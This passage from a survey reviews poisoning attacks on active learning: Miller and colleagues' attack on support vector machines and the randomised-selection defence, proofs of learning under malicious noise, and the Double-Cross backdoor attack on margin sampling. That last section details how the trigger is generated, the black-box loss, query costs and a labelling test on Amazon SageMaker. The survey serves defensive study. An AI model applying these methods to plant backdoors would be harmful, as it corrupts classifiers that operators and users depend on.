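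Over ten trials, the attack raised the test error for about the first 15 labels, but David Miller and colleagues concluded that it only delayed learning. A support vector machine's boundary depends mainly on the samples closest to it, so later labels can undo the effect of earlier ones. As the boundary gets close to the best one, correctly labelled points on it may even help to refine it. In Penzel and colleagues' system of class averages, by contrast, the boundary could settle permanently in the wrong place.

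The ten trials give less evidence than ten separate datasets would, because they all used the same 210 points and differed only in which of them started out labelled. The comparison also doesn't show whether the crafted points caused the delay by misleading the classifier or only by keeping genuine samples from the labeller. A run in which the attacker submitted random points on the boundary would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

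### Fives and sixes

In the second experiment, the classifier had to tell handwritten fives from sixes in MNIST using 784 pixel values. It again started with ten labelled images and a pool of 190, and the test set contained 918 other images. Uncertainty sampling did better than any other selection rule in the study when there was no attack, but it did worst under attack. The attack delayed learning much longer than it had with two-dimensional data.

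David Miller and colleagues link the longer delay to the higher number of dimensions. A line in the plane has only an angle and a position, so a few correct labels roughly determine it. A linear classifier for digits has 784 weights, which gives the attacker many more directions in which a correct label might do little to improve the classifier. But the two experiments also differed in the data and in how the labeller judged crafted samples, so they don't show how much of the delay was due to dimension.

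Some of the projected images looked like a five and a six printed on top of each other. This happens because a support vector machine's weights are a weighted sum of labelled images, positive for one digit and negative for the other, so moving a six towards the boundary adds traces of the labelled fives. The attacks on neural networks described earlier kept their changes small enough to be hard to see, but the projection has no such limit and can produce pixel values outside the normal brightness range.

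David Miller and colleagues criticised the 2014 attack for assuming that the attacker knows the boundary after every label, because an outsider would have to probe the classifier intensively between labels, and the number of queries grows with the number of features. Their own attacker also knew the boundary after every label. But the 2014 attacker knew the true probability of every combination of features and class as well, which they call unrealistic even for an insider.

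A rough count shows how demanding the remaining assumption is. Determining a linear boundary takes as many independent points as there are dimensions, which means two in the plane and 784 for the digits. An attacker who sees only predicted labels can locate each point by starting with two inputs from opposite classes and halving the gap between them ten times, which narrows it about a thousandfold. This takes about 20 queries per round in the plane and about 7,840 for the digits. If the attacker also sees the classifier's exact score w·x + b, 785 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate the digit boundary exactly.

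### Did the labeller have to make mistakes?

The 2014 attack also added one highly uncertain sample per round, chosen to lower accuracy as much as possible once labelled. David Miller and colleagues argue that its success depended on a labeller who gives wrong labels to crafted samples. They infer this from the paper's description of the labeller, though they admit the paper does not state it very clearly. They consider frequent mistakes of this kind unrealistic.

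Near the boundary, it isn't obvious what counts as a mistake. In the two-cloud problem, the true probability that a point belongs to the right-hand class is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x₁))

where x₁ is the point's horizontal position. At x₁ = 0.5 this is 0.88, and at x₁ = 0.1 it is only 0.60. A labeller who always gives the more likely class will put a point at 0.1 in the right-hand class every time. If the labels instead vary as the true classes do, 40% of such points will go to the left-hand class, and no one will have made an error. A labeller who always chooses whichever label harms the classifier more is, in effect, on the attacker's side.

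According to David Miller and colleagues, the 2014 labeller followed neither the more likely class nor the true probabilities. Their own labeller gave the more likely class, which makes the attacker's task harder. The two-cloud experiment therefore shows that an attack can do some damage without labelling errors. The damage was temporary, however. They thought wrong labels would probably have made it last, but they did not test this.

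Later accounts of the 2014 attack differ on the role of labelling errors. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a survey co-written by two of the 2017 authors, says the attack works if the labeller gives "somewhat noisy (adversarial) labels". Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, describe it as a working attack on linear classifiers "with some constraints" and do not mention labelling errors.

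The labels in the digit experiment raise a different doubt because they came from another support vector machine, trained on the entire set of fives and sixes. It gave every genuine digit its true label, but it also had to choose "5" or "6" for an image that combined the two. A person who can't confidently classify a sample may reject it and so defeat the attack, as David Miller and colleagues themselves note when criticising earlier attacks. Their simulated labeller did not have that option. Rejected images would still have used up the labeller's time, but they would not have moved the boundary.

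Wrong labels are more plausible where outsiders do some of the labelling. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) give the example of a shared spam filter that learns from its users' feedback, where an attacker may have access to a legitimate account. An attacker who could both submit a message and label it would not need anyone else to mislabel it. The 2017 assumption of correct labels seems more realistic when the operator employs trained labellers.

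### Mixing selection rules

As a defence, David Miller and colleagues proposed choosing the selection rule at random in each round. With probability m, the learner selects a sample by highest expected utility or at random, and otherwise it uses uncertainty sampling. The attacker's sample is certain to be selected only in the uncertainty sampling rounds. With m = 0.75, crafted samples would receive about four of the first 15 labels instead of all 15. If these samples did not improve the model, the operator would need about a third more labels to get the same number of useful ones.

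Expected utility works well against this attacker because the attacker submits the samples that score lowest on it. The study reports results for mixtures of expected utility and uncertainty sampling, with m set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Higher values of m gave better protection in both experiments. The two rules complement each other, as the digit results show.

| Selection rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, under attack |
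|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling only | Best | Worst |
| Mixtures | All similar | Better as m rises from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Expected utility only | Fast start, poor final boundary | Fast start, poor final boundary |
| Random selection only | Poor | Good |

Expected utality alone picked too many samples from one class. The formula may also contribute to the poor final boundary. It scores unlabelled samples by their agreement with the current classifier, so if the classifier starts out wrong, the formula can favour samples that confirm its errors. Some uncertainty sampling helps correct this. David Miller and colleagues also wanted to keep uncertainty sampling because it is good at finding samples from classes nobody has labelled yet, such as a new type of network attack.

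They judged that mixing caused no significant loss of accuracy or learning speed when there was no attack. The loss does seem to have been small, since the choice of m made little difference on clean data in either experiment, though pure uncertainty sampling did best on the digits. The amount of computation may matter more in practice. Scoring 190 candidates by expected utility requires retraining the classifier 380 times for each label, which would take far too much computation with a large neural network. Random selection needs almost no computation and also withstood the attack, but used alone on clean data it lost much of the benefit of active learning.

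The attacker in these experiments did not adapt to the defence. When the attacker adds one crafted sample per round, random selection rarely picks a poisoned sample. If an attacker could submit thousands, the poisoned samples would get nearly all the labels from the uncertainty rounds and a share of the random labels equal to their share of the pool. Later work on linear classifiers has tried to prove what a learner can still achieve when some points are malicious.

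The 2019 survey extends the defence so that it chooses at random among more rules, including one that selects the sample least like the others and another that selects the sample most likely to belong to a class of interest. This makes the next choice harder to predict and lets one system serve several purposes. But it also gives an attacker more rules to exploit, for instance by making an input unlike anything else in the pool, which is easy to do.

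*Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) recommends dividing the labels equally between the model's least and most confident predictions, because this improved the training of image classifiers. The split would also limit an attacker who submits only highly uncertain images to half of the labels. To take the rest, the attacker would also have to submit images that the model classifies with very high confidence.

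David Miller and colleagues also suggested screening the pool for anomalies before selection, but left this defence for future work. Their attack needs a steady supply of samples on the current boundary, and an unusual number of those might reveal the attack. Karamcheti and colleagues' results suggest that screening could raise false alarms, since a pool can contain large groups of highly uncertain samples that no attacker put there.

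## A proof for linear classifiers when some points are malicious

In 2017, randomly mixing selection rules withstood one attacker, who did not adapt to the defence. A proof can cover every attacker, including those who know the defence, if it assumes a limit on how much of the data they control. Such a proof exists for linear classifiers, and its learner still requests labels only near its current decision boundary.

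### The malicious noise model

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* studies a model of hostile data that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. Each time the learner requests an example, it receives a random point from the true data distribution with its correct label with probability 1 − η. With probability η, the noise rate, an adversary supplies any point with any label. The adversary knows the correct classifier, the data distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

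This adversary is stronger than the 2017 attacker, who had no control over the labels. A guarantee that holds for arbitrary labels also holds when an honest labeller classifies every malicious point correctly.

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Their proof uses two possible classifiers that disagree about two rare points, A and B. The first counts A as positive and B as negative, and the second does the reverse. If the first is correct, 10% of the clean positive examples are A, the rest are a common point, and the adversary always supplies B. If the second is correct, 10% are B and the adversary always supplies A. With a noise rate of 1/11, a learner that requests positive examples receives A, B and the common point in the proportions 1 : 1 : 9 in both cases. The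 adversary corrupts the negative examples in the same way, so requesting those doesn't help either. However many examples it sees, the learner has to guess which classifier is correct, and a wrong guess misclassifies a tenth of the clean positive examples.

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) point out in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* that a slight variant of this argument works even when the clean data are spread evenly over a sphere. They also extend the model to active learning.

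### Labelling inside a shrinking band

The proof builds on the approach that Balcan, Broder and Zhang (2007) developed in *Margin Based Active Learning*. The learner requests labels only for points in a band around its current boundary and narrows the band in each round. "Margin" here means distance from the boundary, not the gap between two class probabilities. The boundary passes through the origin and the weights w have length 1, so the band contains the points with |w·x| < b.

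Suppose the current classifier misclassifies 8% of points and the goal is to halve that. The learner considers only new classifiers at a small angle to the current one. These disagree with the current classifier mostly on points near its boundary, so a wide enough band around that boundary contains nearly all the points they label differently. Say the band holds 20% of the data and the new classifier's errors outside it amount to at most 2% of all points. The new classifier can then misclassify 10% of the points inside the band, which adds another 2%, for a total of at most 4%. In the next round, the band holds 10% of the data, and an error rate of 10% inside it is again low enough.

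Each round is therefore about equally difficult and needs about the same number of labels. Getting the error from 50% to below 1% takes six halvings, and getting it below 0.01% takes 13. A learner that labels random points would need roughly a hundred times as many labels to reach 0.01% as to reach 1%. Balcan and Long proved in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) that, without noise, the total number of labels grows roughly as d · log(1/ε), where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the target error. Their learner looks for a classifier that agrees with every label so far, so a single malicious label could leave no classifier that fits.

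The narrowing band also gives the adversary an opening. The band holds fewer clean points each round, but the adversary can put every malicious point inside it. If the band holds a share B of the clean points, the malicious share of the points in the band is

η / (η + (1 − η)B)

which is the enrichment calculation from earlier with all of the poison surviving selection. The table shows the result for a noise rate of 0.1%.

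| Clean points that fall in the band | Malicious share of the band |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

To reach an error of ε, the learner has to narrow the band until it holds a share of the data roughly proportional to ε. Malicious points then make up around η/ε of the points in the band, up to a constant factor, and this share is small only if η is a small fraction of ε. Kearns and Li's limit on η is also close to ε, so the concentration of malicious points in the band need not lower the η that the learner can tolerate by more than a constant factor.

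### How the algorithm limits the damage

Awasthi and colleagues start from any classifier at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the correct one. Either a random direction or its opposite meets this condition, and a few labelled examples are enough to tell which. Each round of their algorithm then has five steps.

1. The learner draws unlabelled points and keeps those inside the current band.
2. It gives each of these points a weight between 0 and 1, based only on their positions.
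3. It picks points at random, in proportion to their weights, and requests their labels.
4. It finds a new classifier, close to the current one, with a low training loss on the labelled points.
5. It discards the points, narrows the band and starts again.

The third step chooses at random, so a point exactly on the boundary has no priority over other points in the band, unlike in the support vector machine experiments.

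The weights are needed because of the training loss. For a point x with label y, which is +1 or −1, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ)

where τ shrinks in proportion to the band. The loss is zero if the point is on the correct side by at least τ, and it grows without limit on the wrong side. A single malicious point can exploit this by lying near the boundary but very far along it.

Suppose the current boundary in the plane is the vertical axis, so w = (1, 0), and both b and τ are 0.1. To reach the correct boundary, w has to turn by 0.05 radians, about three degrees, towards (0, 1). The adversary submits the point (0.05, 100) with a negative label. Its loss is 1.5 now, but would be 51.5 after the correct turn and zero after an equal turn the wrong way. For a clean positive point at (0.05, 1), the correct turn lowers the loss by only 0.5, so it would take about a hundred such points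 to offset the malicious one.

Discarding very distant points would stop this attack but not a subtler one. In 100 dimensions, a clean point typically lies about 10 units from the origin, with its length spread over all the dimensions. The adversary can submit many points of the same length that all lie in one direction. None looks unusual alone, but as a group they vary far more in that direction than clean points do.

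Awasthi and colleagues therefore choose the weights q(x) so that, for every classifier w that the learner might pick next,

average of q(x) · (w·x)² ≤ c(r² + b²)

where r is the greatest permitted distance between the new weights and the current ones, and c is a constant. The weights must also average nearly 1, so the algorithm can't meet the condition by discarding most of the data.

The right-hand side comes from the spread of clean data. The value w·x is the sum of two parts, one from the current classifier and one from the difference between w and that classifier. Inside the band, the first part is at most b, and for clean points the second is typically no larger than r. With r and b both at 0.1, r² + b² is 0.02, whereas the average square in an arbitrary direction is about 1. Suppose that 10% of the points in the band lie 10 units out in the same direction. A classifier with a component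 of 0.1 in that direction gives each of them a value of about 1, which adds 0.1, or five times r² + b², to the average square. If c is small enough for this to break the condition, the algorithm has to lower the weights of some of these points.

Although there are infinitely many possible classifiers, the algorithm only has to find the one with the greatest weighted spread and correct the weights if that spread breaks the condition. This catches the adversary because, as Shen and Zhang (2020) explain in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, malicious points can't raise the loss much unless they also produce a much larger spread for some nearby classifier.

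The algorithm never has to identify the malicious points. Weights of 0 for them and 1 for clean points would satisfy the conditions, so a solution exists, but the algorithm may find a different one that keeps many malicious points. Their contribution to the average loss is still at most

D + √D · √V / τ

where D is their share of the total weight and V is the weighted average of (w·x)². The condition on the weights keeps √V/τ below a fixed number in every round. D is at most a constant times η/ε, plus a small allowance. If the noise rate is low enough compared with ε, the new classifier therefore makes few enough errors in the band for the next round to go ahead.

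### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the clean data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. "Isotropic" means that the mean is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction. "Log-concave" means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function, as it is for the normal distribution, so the density cannot have separate peaks. The theorem also assumes that some linear classifier through the origin classifies every clean point correctly.

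Under these assumptions, there are positive constants C and ε₀ such that the following holds for every target error ε below ε₀ and every failure probability δ. If η < Cε, the algorithm finds a classifier with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. It takes about log(1/ε) rounds, and in round k the number of labels is at most a constant times

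d · log(d/(εδ)) · (d + log(k/δ))

Awasthi and colleagues describe this as the first polynomial-time active learner for linear classifiers that tolerates malicious noise.

The theorem does not give a value for C, so an operator can't use it to decide whether 1% or 0.001% of malicious points is safe. The label bound is also too large to be practical. For images of 784 pixels, d² alone is 614,656, while MNIST contains only 70,000 images. The bound does show that increasing accuracy still takes few additional labels, even with an adversary present.

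Awasthi and colleagues also describe simpler methods, which show how much each part of the algorithm contributes. Minimising the loss over all the data tolerates a noise rate of about ε²/√d. Working in a narrowing band raises this to about ε/√d, provided no malicious point is unusually far out. Adding the weights and analysing the spread more closely raises it to about ε. For 784 dimensions and a target error of 1%, ignoring constants, these rates are 0.0004%, 0.04% and 1%. Focusing on the boundary makes this learner more robust, even though it concentrates the malicious points. The algorithm also improved the known noise tolerance for learners that label every point.

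The two-cloud problem from 2017 falls outside the theorem because its data have two peaks. Awasthi and colleagues expect the analysis to extend to somewhat broader distributions, but the analysis needs a reasonable number of clean points near the correct boundary. If a wide gap separates the classes, the only points in a narrow band around that boundary are malicious. Awasthi and colleagues note that such problems are usually easier to learn and might need a different treatment.

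### Fewer labels and stronger adversaries

Later work reduced the number of labels needed. Shen and Zhang considered classifiers in which only s of the d weights are nonzero, such as a spam filter that depends on a few dozen words out of many thousands. Their algorithm tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε, and the number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to s, with only logarithmic factors in d and 1/ε. Even when all the weights are nonzero, the number of labels is roughly proportional to d instead of d².

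Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, reanalysed the original algorithm and showed that it needs about d/ε unlabelled points, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the original analysis gave a number that grew as d³. Shen also proved that the algorithm withstands "nasty noise", in which the adversary sees a whole batch of clean points and chooses which to replace. This covers an attacker who removes the most informative samples, as in the deleting attack of 2012. The proof requires a new batch in each round, so it doesn't apply to a single pool that the attacker corrupts once, before learning begins.

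Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that the effect of an attacker's extra power to choose which points to replace differs greatly between algorithms that must work for every data distribution and those designed for one known distribution.

In all these results, the tolerable noise rate shrinks with the target error. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, removed this dependence by assuming that the clean data form a mixture of log-concave clusters and leave a gap around the correct boundary. Kearns and Li's limit, which assumes nothing about the data, doesn't apply under these conditions. But the proof covers noise rates only up to 1/2³², about one malicious point in four billion. Shen made little effort to improve this constant, and says the approach can't bring it close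 to one half. The algorithm weights the data points once and needs a label for every point, so it isn't an active learner. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the constant rate to classifiers with few nonzero weights.

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose error is at most η + ε, where η is the fraction of malicious points and ε can be as small as desired. No earlier efficient algorithm achieved this, even for linear classifiers on normally distributed data. The bound has no unknown constant multiplying η, so with 1% malicious points the error can be brought arbitrarily close to 1%. This result also assumes that the learner receives all the labels.

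All of these proofs need most of the data to be clean, but in hiring or lending, every applicant may have a reason to change the features the classifier sees. Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025), in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, studied active learning when everyone responds to the classifier in this way. Each person knows the current classifier and changes their features if the cost of getting a positive decision is below its value. Anyone who still receives a negative decision had nothing to gain from changing their features, so they left them unaltered. The learner requests labels only for such people near the boundary and needs roughly d · log(1/ε) labels. This works because the applicants want a positive decision. An attacker who wants to corrupt the classifier could submit an altered application that receives a negative decision, and the learner would treat it as honest.

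### Why the proof does not cover deep networks

The theorem does not apply to deep networks because several of its main assumptions fail. A network's boundary is curved, and its confidence scores do not measure distance from that boundary. Its training loss is not convex, so the learner is not guaranteed to find a near-optimal classifier. Photographs do not follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, so the spread of clean points near the boundary is unknown, and the algorithm needs that value to set its weights.

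The proof also relies on a close link between weights and predictions. For linear classifiers on isotropic data, a small angle between two weight vectors means the classifiers disagree on few points, and vice versa. But two neural networks can have very different parameters and make the same predictions. Retraining can also change the features a network uses, so a sample that looked ordinary in one round may look unusual in the next.

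The assumption of a fixed noise rate can also fail, even for linear classifiers, because an attacker who can freely upload samples to a public pool can raise the rate. The operator would have to limit each contributor's share of the data before relying on any bound of the form η < Cε.

Low error on clean data also gives a network less protection against backdoors than it gives a linear classifier. In the linear case, isotropic data vary in every direction, so a classifier with low error must have nearly the correct weights, and a small trigger can't move its score much further than it would move the correct classifier's. In real images, some pixels hardly vary. These pixels can have a large influence on a model's output without causing more errors on clean images, so a trigger placed there can change the prediction.

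## The Double-Cross attack on margin sampling, 2021

The 2017 attack on linear classifiers slowed learning, but later labels could undo the damage. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) used margin sampling to plant a backdoor in a deep network. The attacker submits ordinary photographs that carry a faint trigger, and honest labellers give each photograph its correct class. After retraining, the network assigns that class to other images carrying the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images stays the same.

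The paper's example is a classifier that blocks racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that all contain the same faint noise, waits for labellers to mark them as acceptable, and later adds the noise to racist ones.

Brad Miller and colleagues warned in 2014 that adversaries could exploit active learning, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that Miller's group did not address how adversaries would get the desired labels from people. Double-Cross predates Zhi and colleagues' backdoor method by four years.

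A triggered photograph has to be chosen by the selection rule, look normal to the labeller and teach the model to associate the trigger with the target class. A trigger that meets one of these requirements can fail another. For example, many earlier backdoor attacks used a small square in the corner of the image. A model will probably still recognise a cat in such an image with high confidence, so margin sampling would not select it.

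### What the attacker knows

The attack targets a deployed model that retrains on a stream of new images. The system sends an image to a labeller if its margin is below a threshold, which was 0.3 in most of the experiments. The attacker can query the model and submit unlabelled images, but doesn't know the network's design or parameters. A grey-box attacker sees confidence scores and knows that the system uses margin sampling. A black-box attacker sees only predicted labels and doesn't know the selection rule.

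Earlier clean-label backdoor attacks assumed that all the attacker's images would be in the training set before training began, and that the model would train on each one many times. In the Double-Cross experiments, the model trains on each selected image only once, so it has less opportunity to learn the trigger.

However, the stream makes it easier for an attacker's image to be selected. With a threshold of 0.3, an image with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.26 for its two leading classes has a margin of 0.29 and goes to the labeller, even though the model clearly favours one class. In a pool with a fixed number of labels, the same image would be passed over for genuine images with margins near zero. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that pool-based selection doesn't rule out their attack, but they tested only streams.

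### Two aims in one loss

The attacker creates the trigger with a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into a pattern of noise. The generator does not take as input the photograph to which the attacker will add the pattern, so the pattern cannot depend on the details of any one picture. The attacker trains the generator with photographs of the target class because an honest labeller will assign them to that class.

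For each photograph, the attacker first measures the size of the pattern as the square root of its summed squared values. A pattern that is too large receives a penalty because a person might notice it. A pattern that is too small also receives one, since otherwise the generator could satisfy the limit by producing no pattern at all. If the size is acceptable, the attacker adds the pattern to the photograph, queries the model and applies a penalty that grows with the margin. Over a batch of photographs, the generator learns to reduce

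loss = sum of the size penalties + average of the margin penalties

Each photograph contributes to only one of the two terms. If the size is wrong, the attacker skips the query.

The loss sums the size penalties but averages the margin penalties, so one conspicuous pattern raises it much more than one unselected image does. In a batch of 50, a size penalty of 5 on one photograph raises the loss by 5, while an extra margin penalty of 5 on one of the other 49 raises it by only about 0.1. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues chose this weighting because an attacker can replace an ignored image by submitting another, whereas a visible trigger could alert a labeller to the whole attack.

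Plain noise works fairly well. In one example with Rottweilers as the target class, a simple noise pattern about as faint as a learned one succeeded about 60% of the time. The learned patterns did better, but simple noise needs no training, which matters to operators considering query limits as a defence.

### When only the predicted label is visible

A black-box attacker can't compute the margin, so the loss uses the predicted class instead. It includes a penalty if the model still assigns the photograph to its correct class, which is the target class, and no penalty if the model misclassifies it. The reasoning is that a model probably has low confidence in its prediction when it misclassifies an image.

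Four possible predictions for a triggered photograph show how well this substitute works. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would select the second and third.

| Probability of target class | Highest other probability | Margin | Grey-box penalty | Black-box penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | High | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Low | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Low | No |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | High | No |

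The black-box signal is wrong in the second row, where it penalises an image that the system would select, and in the last row, where it accepts an image that the system would ignore. The error in the last row is worse for the attacker. But the penalty falls to zero as soon as the prediction changes, so pushing an image further into the wrong class does not reduce it any more. This and the limit on the trigger's size should leave many images not far past the decision boundary, where their margins are small.

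This version doesn't compute a margin, so the attacker also doesn't need to know that the operator uses margin sampling. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues acknowledge that a grey-box attacker who optimises for the wrong selection rule might do worse, but they leave testing this to future work.

### How the model learns the trigger

The attacker adds the same trigger to all the photographs and submits them. The photographs differ in background, lighting and pose, but all share the trigger and receive the same label, so the model can use the trigger to predict the class.

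The uncertainty that gets a triggered image selected also gives it more influence on the next version of the model. Classifiers usually train on the loss −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Raising that class's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. For a photograph that the model classifies correctly with a probability of 0.98, the rate is 0.02. If the trigger has reduced the probability to 0.45, the rate is 0.55, or 27.5 times as high.

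The generator creates a trigger intended to make the current model less likely to recognise photographs of the target class. Retraining on the labeller's correct answers reverses this effect, because the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

When the attacker later uses the backdoor, the image no longer has to pass the selection rule or a labeller. The attacker can therefore make the trigger stronger than it was in the training images, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that this raised the success rate. A linear approximation shows why. Suppose an image's correct class leads the target class by 4 points in the model's raw scores, and the trigger adds 1.5 points to the target class, which is too little to change the prediction. Tripling the trigger's strength adds 4.5 points, so the model predicts the target class. A deep network won't respond in exact proportion,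 but the attack succeeds as long as the stronger trigger overcomes the 4-point lead.

The reported success rates therefore apply to a stronger trigger than the one labellers must not notice. On ImageNet, test triggers were up to four times as strong as those in training. On the smaller images, test triggers were 1.5 times as strong, and the average trigger's size, by the same square-root measure, stayed below 16% of the clean image's.

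### Results on three sets of images

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In these experiments they simulated the active-learning loop and gave every selected image its true label.

| Images | Attacker's access | Rounds of retraining | Triggered images per round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
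| ImageNet | Grey-box and black-box | Usually one | 778 in one example | Over 90% in the best settings |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 50 | 28 on average | 67.67% on average |
| SVHN | Black-box | 50 | 283 on average | 48.14% on average |

The ImageNet figure is for the best settings, while the other two are averages over all ten possible target classes. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 84.94% with airplanes as the target and 67.63% with deer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tuned the attack on a single CIFAR-10 class, cats, and used the same training settings for every other class of small images. They note that tuning for each class separately might have raised the rates.

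They also found it harder to hide a trigger in small images, as earlier work on adversarial noise had. This fits the linear calculation for uncertainty scores, in which many tiny changes add up to a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The attack succeeded less often on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, the other small-image dataset, but the number of triggered images doesn't explain this, because SVHN received about ten times as many per round.

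A larger network gave no clear protection. The attack's success rate on four versions of the same CIFAR-10 design was 81.99% with 20 layers, 73.26% with 32, 64.43% with 44 and 78.44% with 56.

### Fewer images and repeated rounds

In the ImageNet experiments, triggered images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. With Rottweilers as the target, the model trained on 778 triggered images and about 1.2 million others, or roughly 0.06%. The triggered images were still a large part of the data for learning the Rottweiler class, since 778 is about 60% of the roughly 1,280 images in an average ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, the average of 28 triggered images per round was only 0.56% of the 5,000 images in the target class, but the attack ran for 50 rounds.

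Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also limited the number of Rottweiler images with the trigger. The success rate fell with 512 images but remained fairly high, and fell further with 256. Sending 256 images in each of two successive rounds succeeded more often than sending 512 in a single round. Splitting the attack also puts fewer suspicious images in each round. In another test, with toy terriers as the target, fainter triggers reached high success rates when the attack continued over more rounds.

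As the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class, it should grow more confident about triggered photographs of that class, and fewer of them will have a small margin. An attacker who keeps reusing the trigger would eventually be unable to get these images labelled, but the backdoor would already work by then. The CIFAR-10 results are averaged over 50 rounds, so they show that triggered images reached the labeller but not whether their number declined.

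### The cost in queries

Training one generator on ImageNet took at most about 520,000 queries to the model, and the actual number was lower because the attacker skipped the query whenever the pattern had the wrong size. At one query per second, 520,000 queries take six days, and at ten per second, about 14 hours. A small service would probably notice this many queries, but a public service with millions of users might not if the attacker spread them over many accounts, since each query looks like an ordinary request.

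Stopping the training early reduced the number of queries. The model could still learn the resulting trigger, but it was often easier to see. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues obtained some faint triggers with few queries, although this depended heavily on the generator's random starting point. A limit on queries therefore increases the risk that the labeller will notice the trigger, but it would not stop an attacker who uses plain noise.

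### The test on Amazon SageMaker

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the selection and labelling steps on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform whose labelling service could send images to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used their own ImageNet classifier as the victim, so the test did not affect other customers. SageMaker's template used margin sampling by default and sent images with a margin below 0.5 to a person.

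All the triggered images met this condition. This was expected, because they came from the earlier experiments, which used the same model and a stricter threshold of 0.3.

For the labelling test, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues prepared two sets of 500 images, one with grey-box triggers and one with black-box triggers. Each set contained 100 images from each of five classes. In three classes (recreational vehicles, Rottweilers and crayfish), 35 of the 100 images carried a trigger. Three workers labelled each image by choosing one of the five classes or "unsure". Nobody warned them about manipulated images, and SageMaker's guidelines for labelling tasks did not mention the possibility. The whole job took less than an hour.

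Workers gave the desired label to 98.1% of the 210 triggered images, compared with 99.1% of the clean images. The four failures were all images of crayfish marked "unsure", three of them with black-box triggers. No worker put a triggered image in a wrong class. The one-point difference could easily be chance in a test of this size.

The choice of classes made the task easy, since almost anyone can tell a Rottweiler from a recreational vehicle, a crayfish, a hummingbird or an owl, even in a slightly noisy picture. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and a worker who had to choose among them would make more mistakes with or without a trigger. The result shows that the triggers did not hide the object or make many workers suspicious, but labellers might give the attacker's label less often in a harder task.

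The test also lacks a figure for how many clean images would have passed the threshold. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sent the workers clean images for comparison without selecting those images for a small margin. The 21% share of triggered images in the labelling job was therefore their choice and does not measure enrichment. If poison is rare, the enrichment factor is about 50 when 2% of clean images fall below a margin of 0.5, and about 5 when 20% do. Their classifier misclassifies roughly a quarter of ImageNet test images, so a threshold of 0.5 might let through many clean ones.

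The experiments did not include retraining the model on SageMaker with the workers' labels. The evidence for the backdoor therefore comes from the simulated loop, while the SageMaker test shows how people label triggered images. Since the workers labelled nearly all of these images as the simulation assumed, combining the two results is reasonable for these three classes. Human labellers were not tested on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, where triggers are harder to hide.

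### How the service selects samples now

Nobody can repeat the 2020 test in the same form. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), and is no longer an option for SageMaker's labelling service, Ground Truth. Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Existing customers can still use it with their own staff or an outside labelling company.

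AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes the current process. People first label a random sample. The service trains a model on part of this sample and uses the rest as validation data to find a confidence threshold above which the model's labels should agree with people's at least 95% of the time for image and text classification. The service then labels every object above the threshold and sends low-confidence objects to people. It uses their labels to update the model, calculates a new threshold, and repeats the cycle until every object has a label or the budget runs out.

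This differs from the 2020 setup in ways that affect an attacker. The threshold now depends on the data and changes every round, whereas the template had a fixed margin of 0.5. The first batch is random, so poisoned images are no more likely to be selected for it than others. AWS doesn't offer automated labelling for streaming jobs, so the attacker must plant images in the dataset before the job starts. Unless the customer begins with a model from an earlier job, the model that will score those images doesn't exist yet, so the attacker can't query it. Customers can also build an active-learning process around their own model, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did, and these restrictions may not apply there.

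### Robust training as a defence

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so it might stop a faint trigger from lowering the margin or becoming a useful clue. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this defense on CIFAR-10. They started with a published model that other researchers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.5 in total size, and continued adversarial training in every round of the attack.

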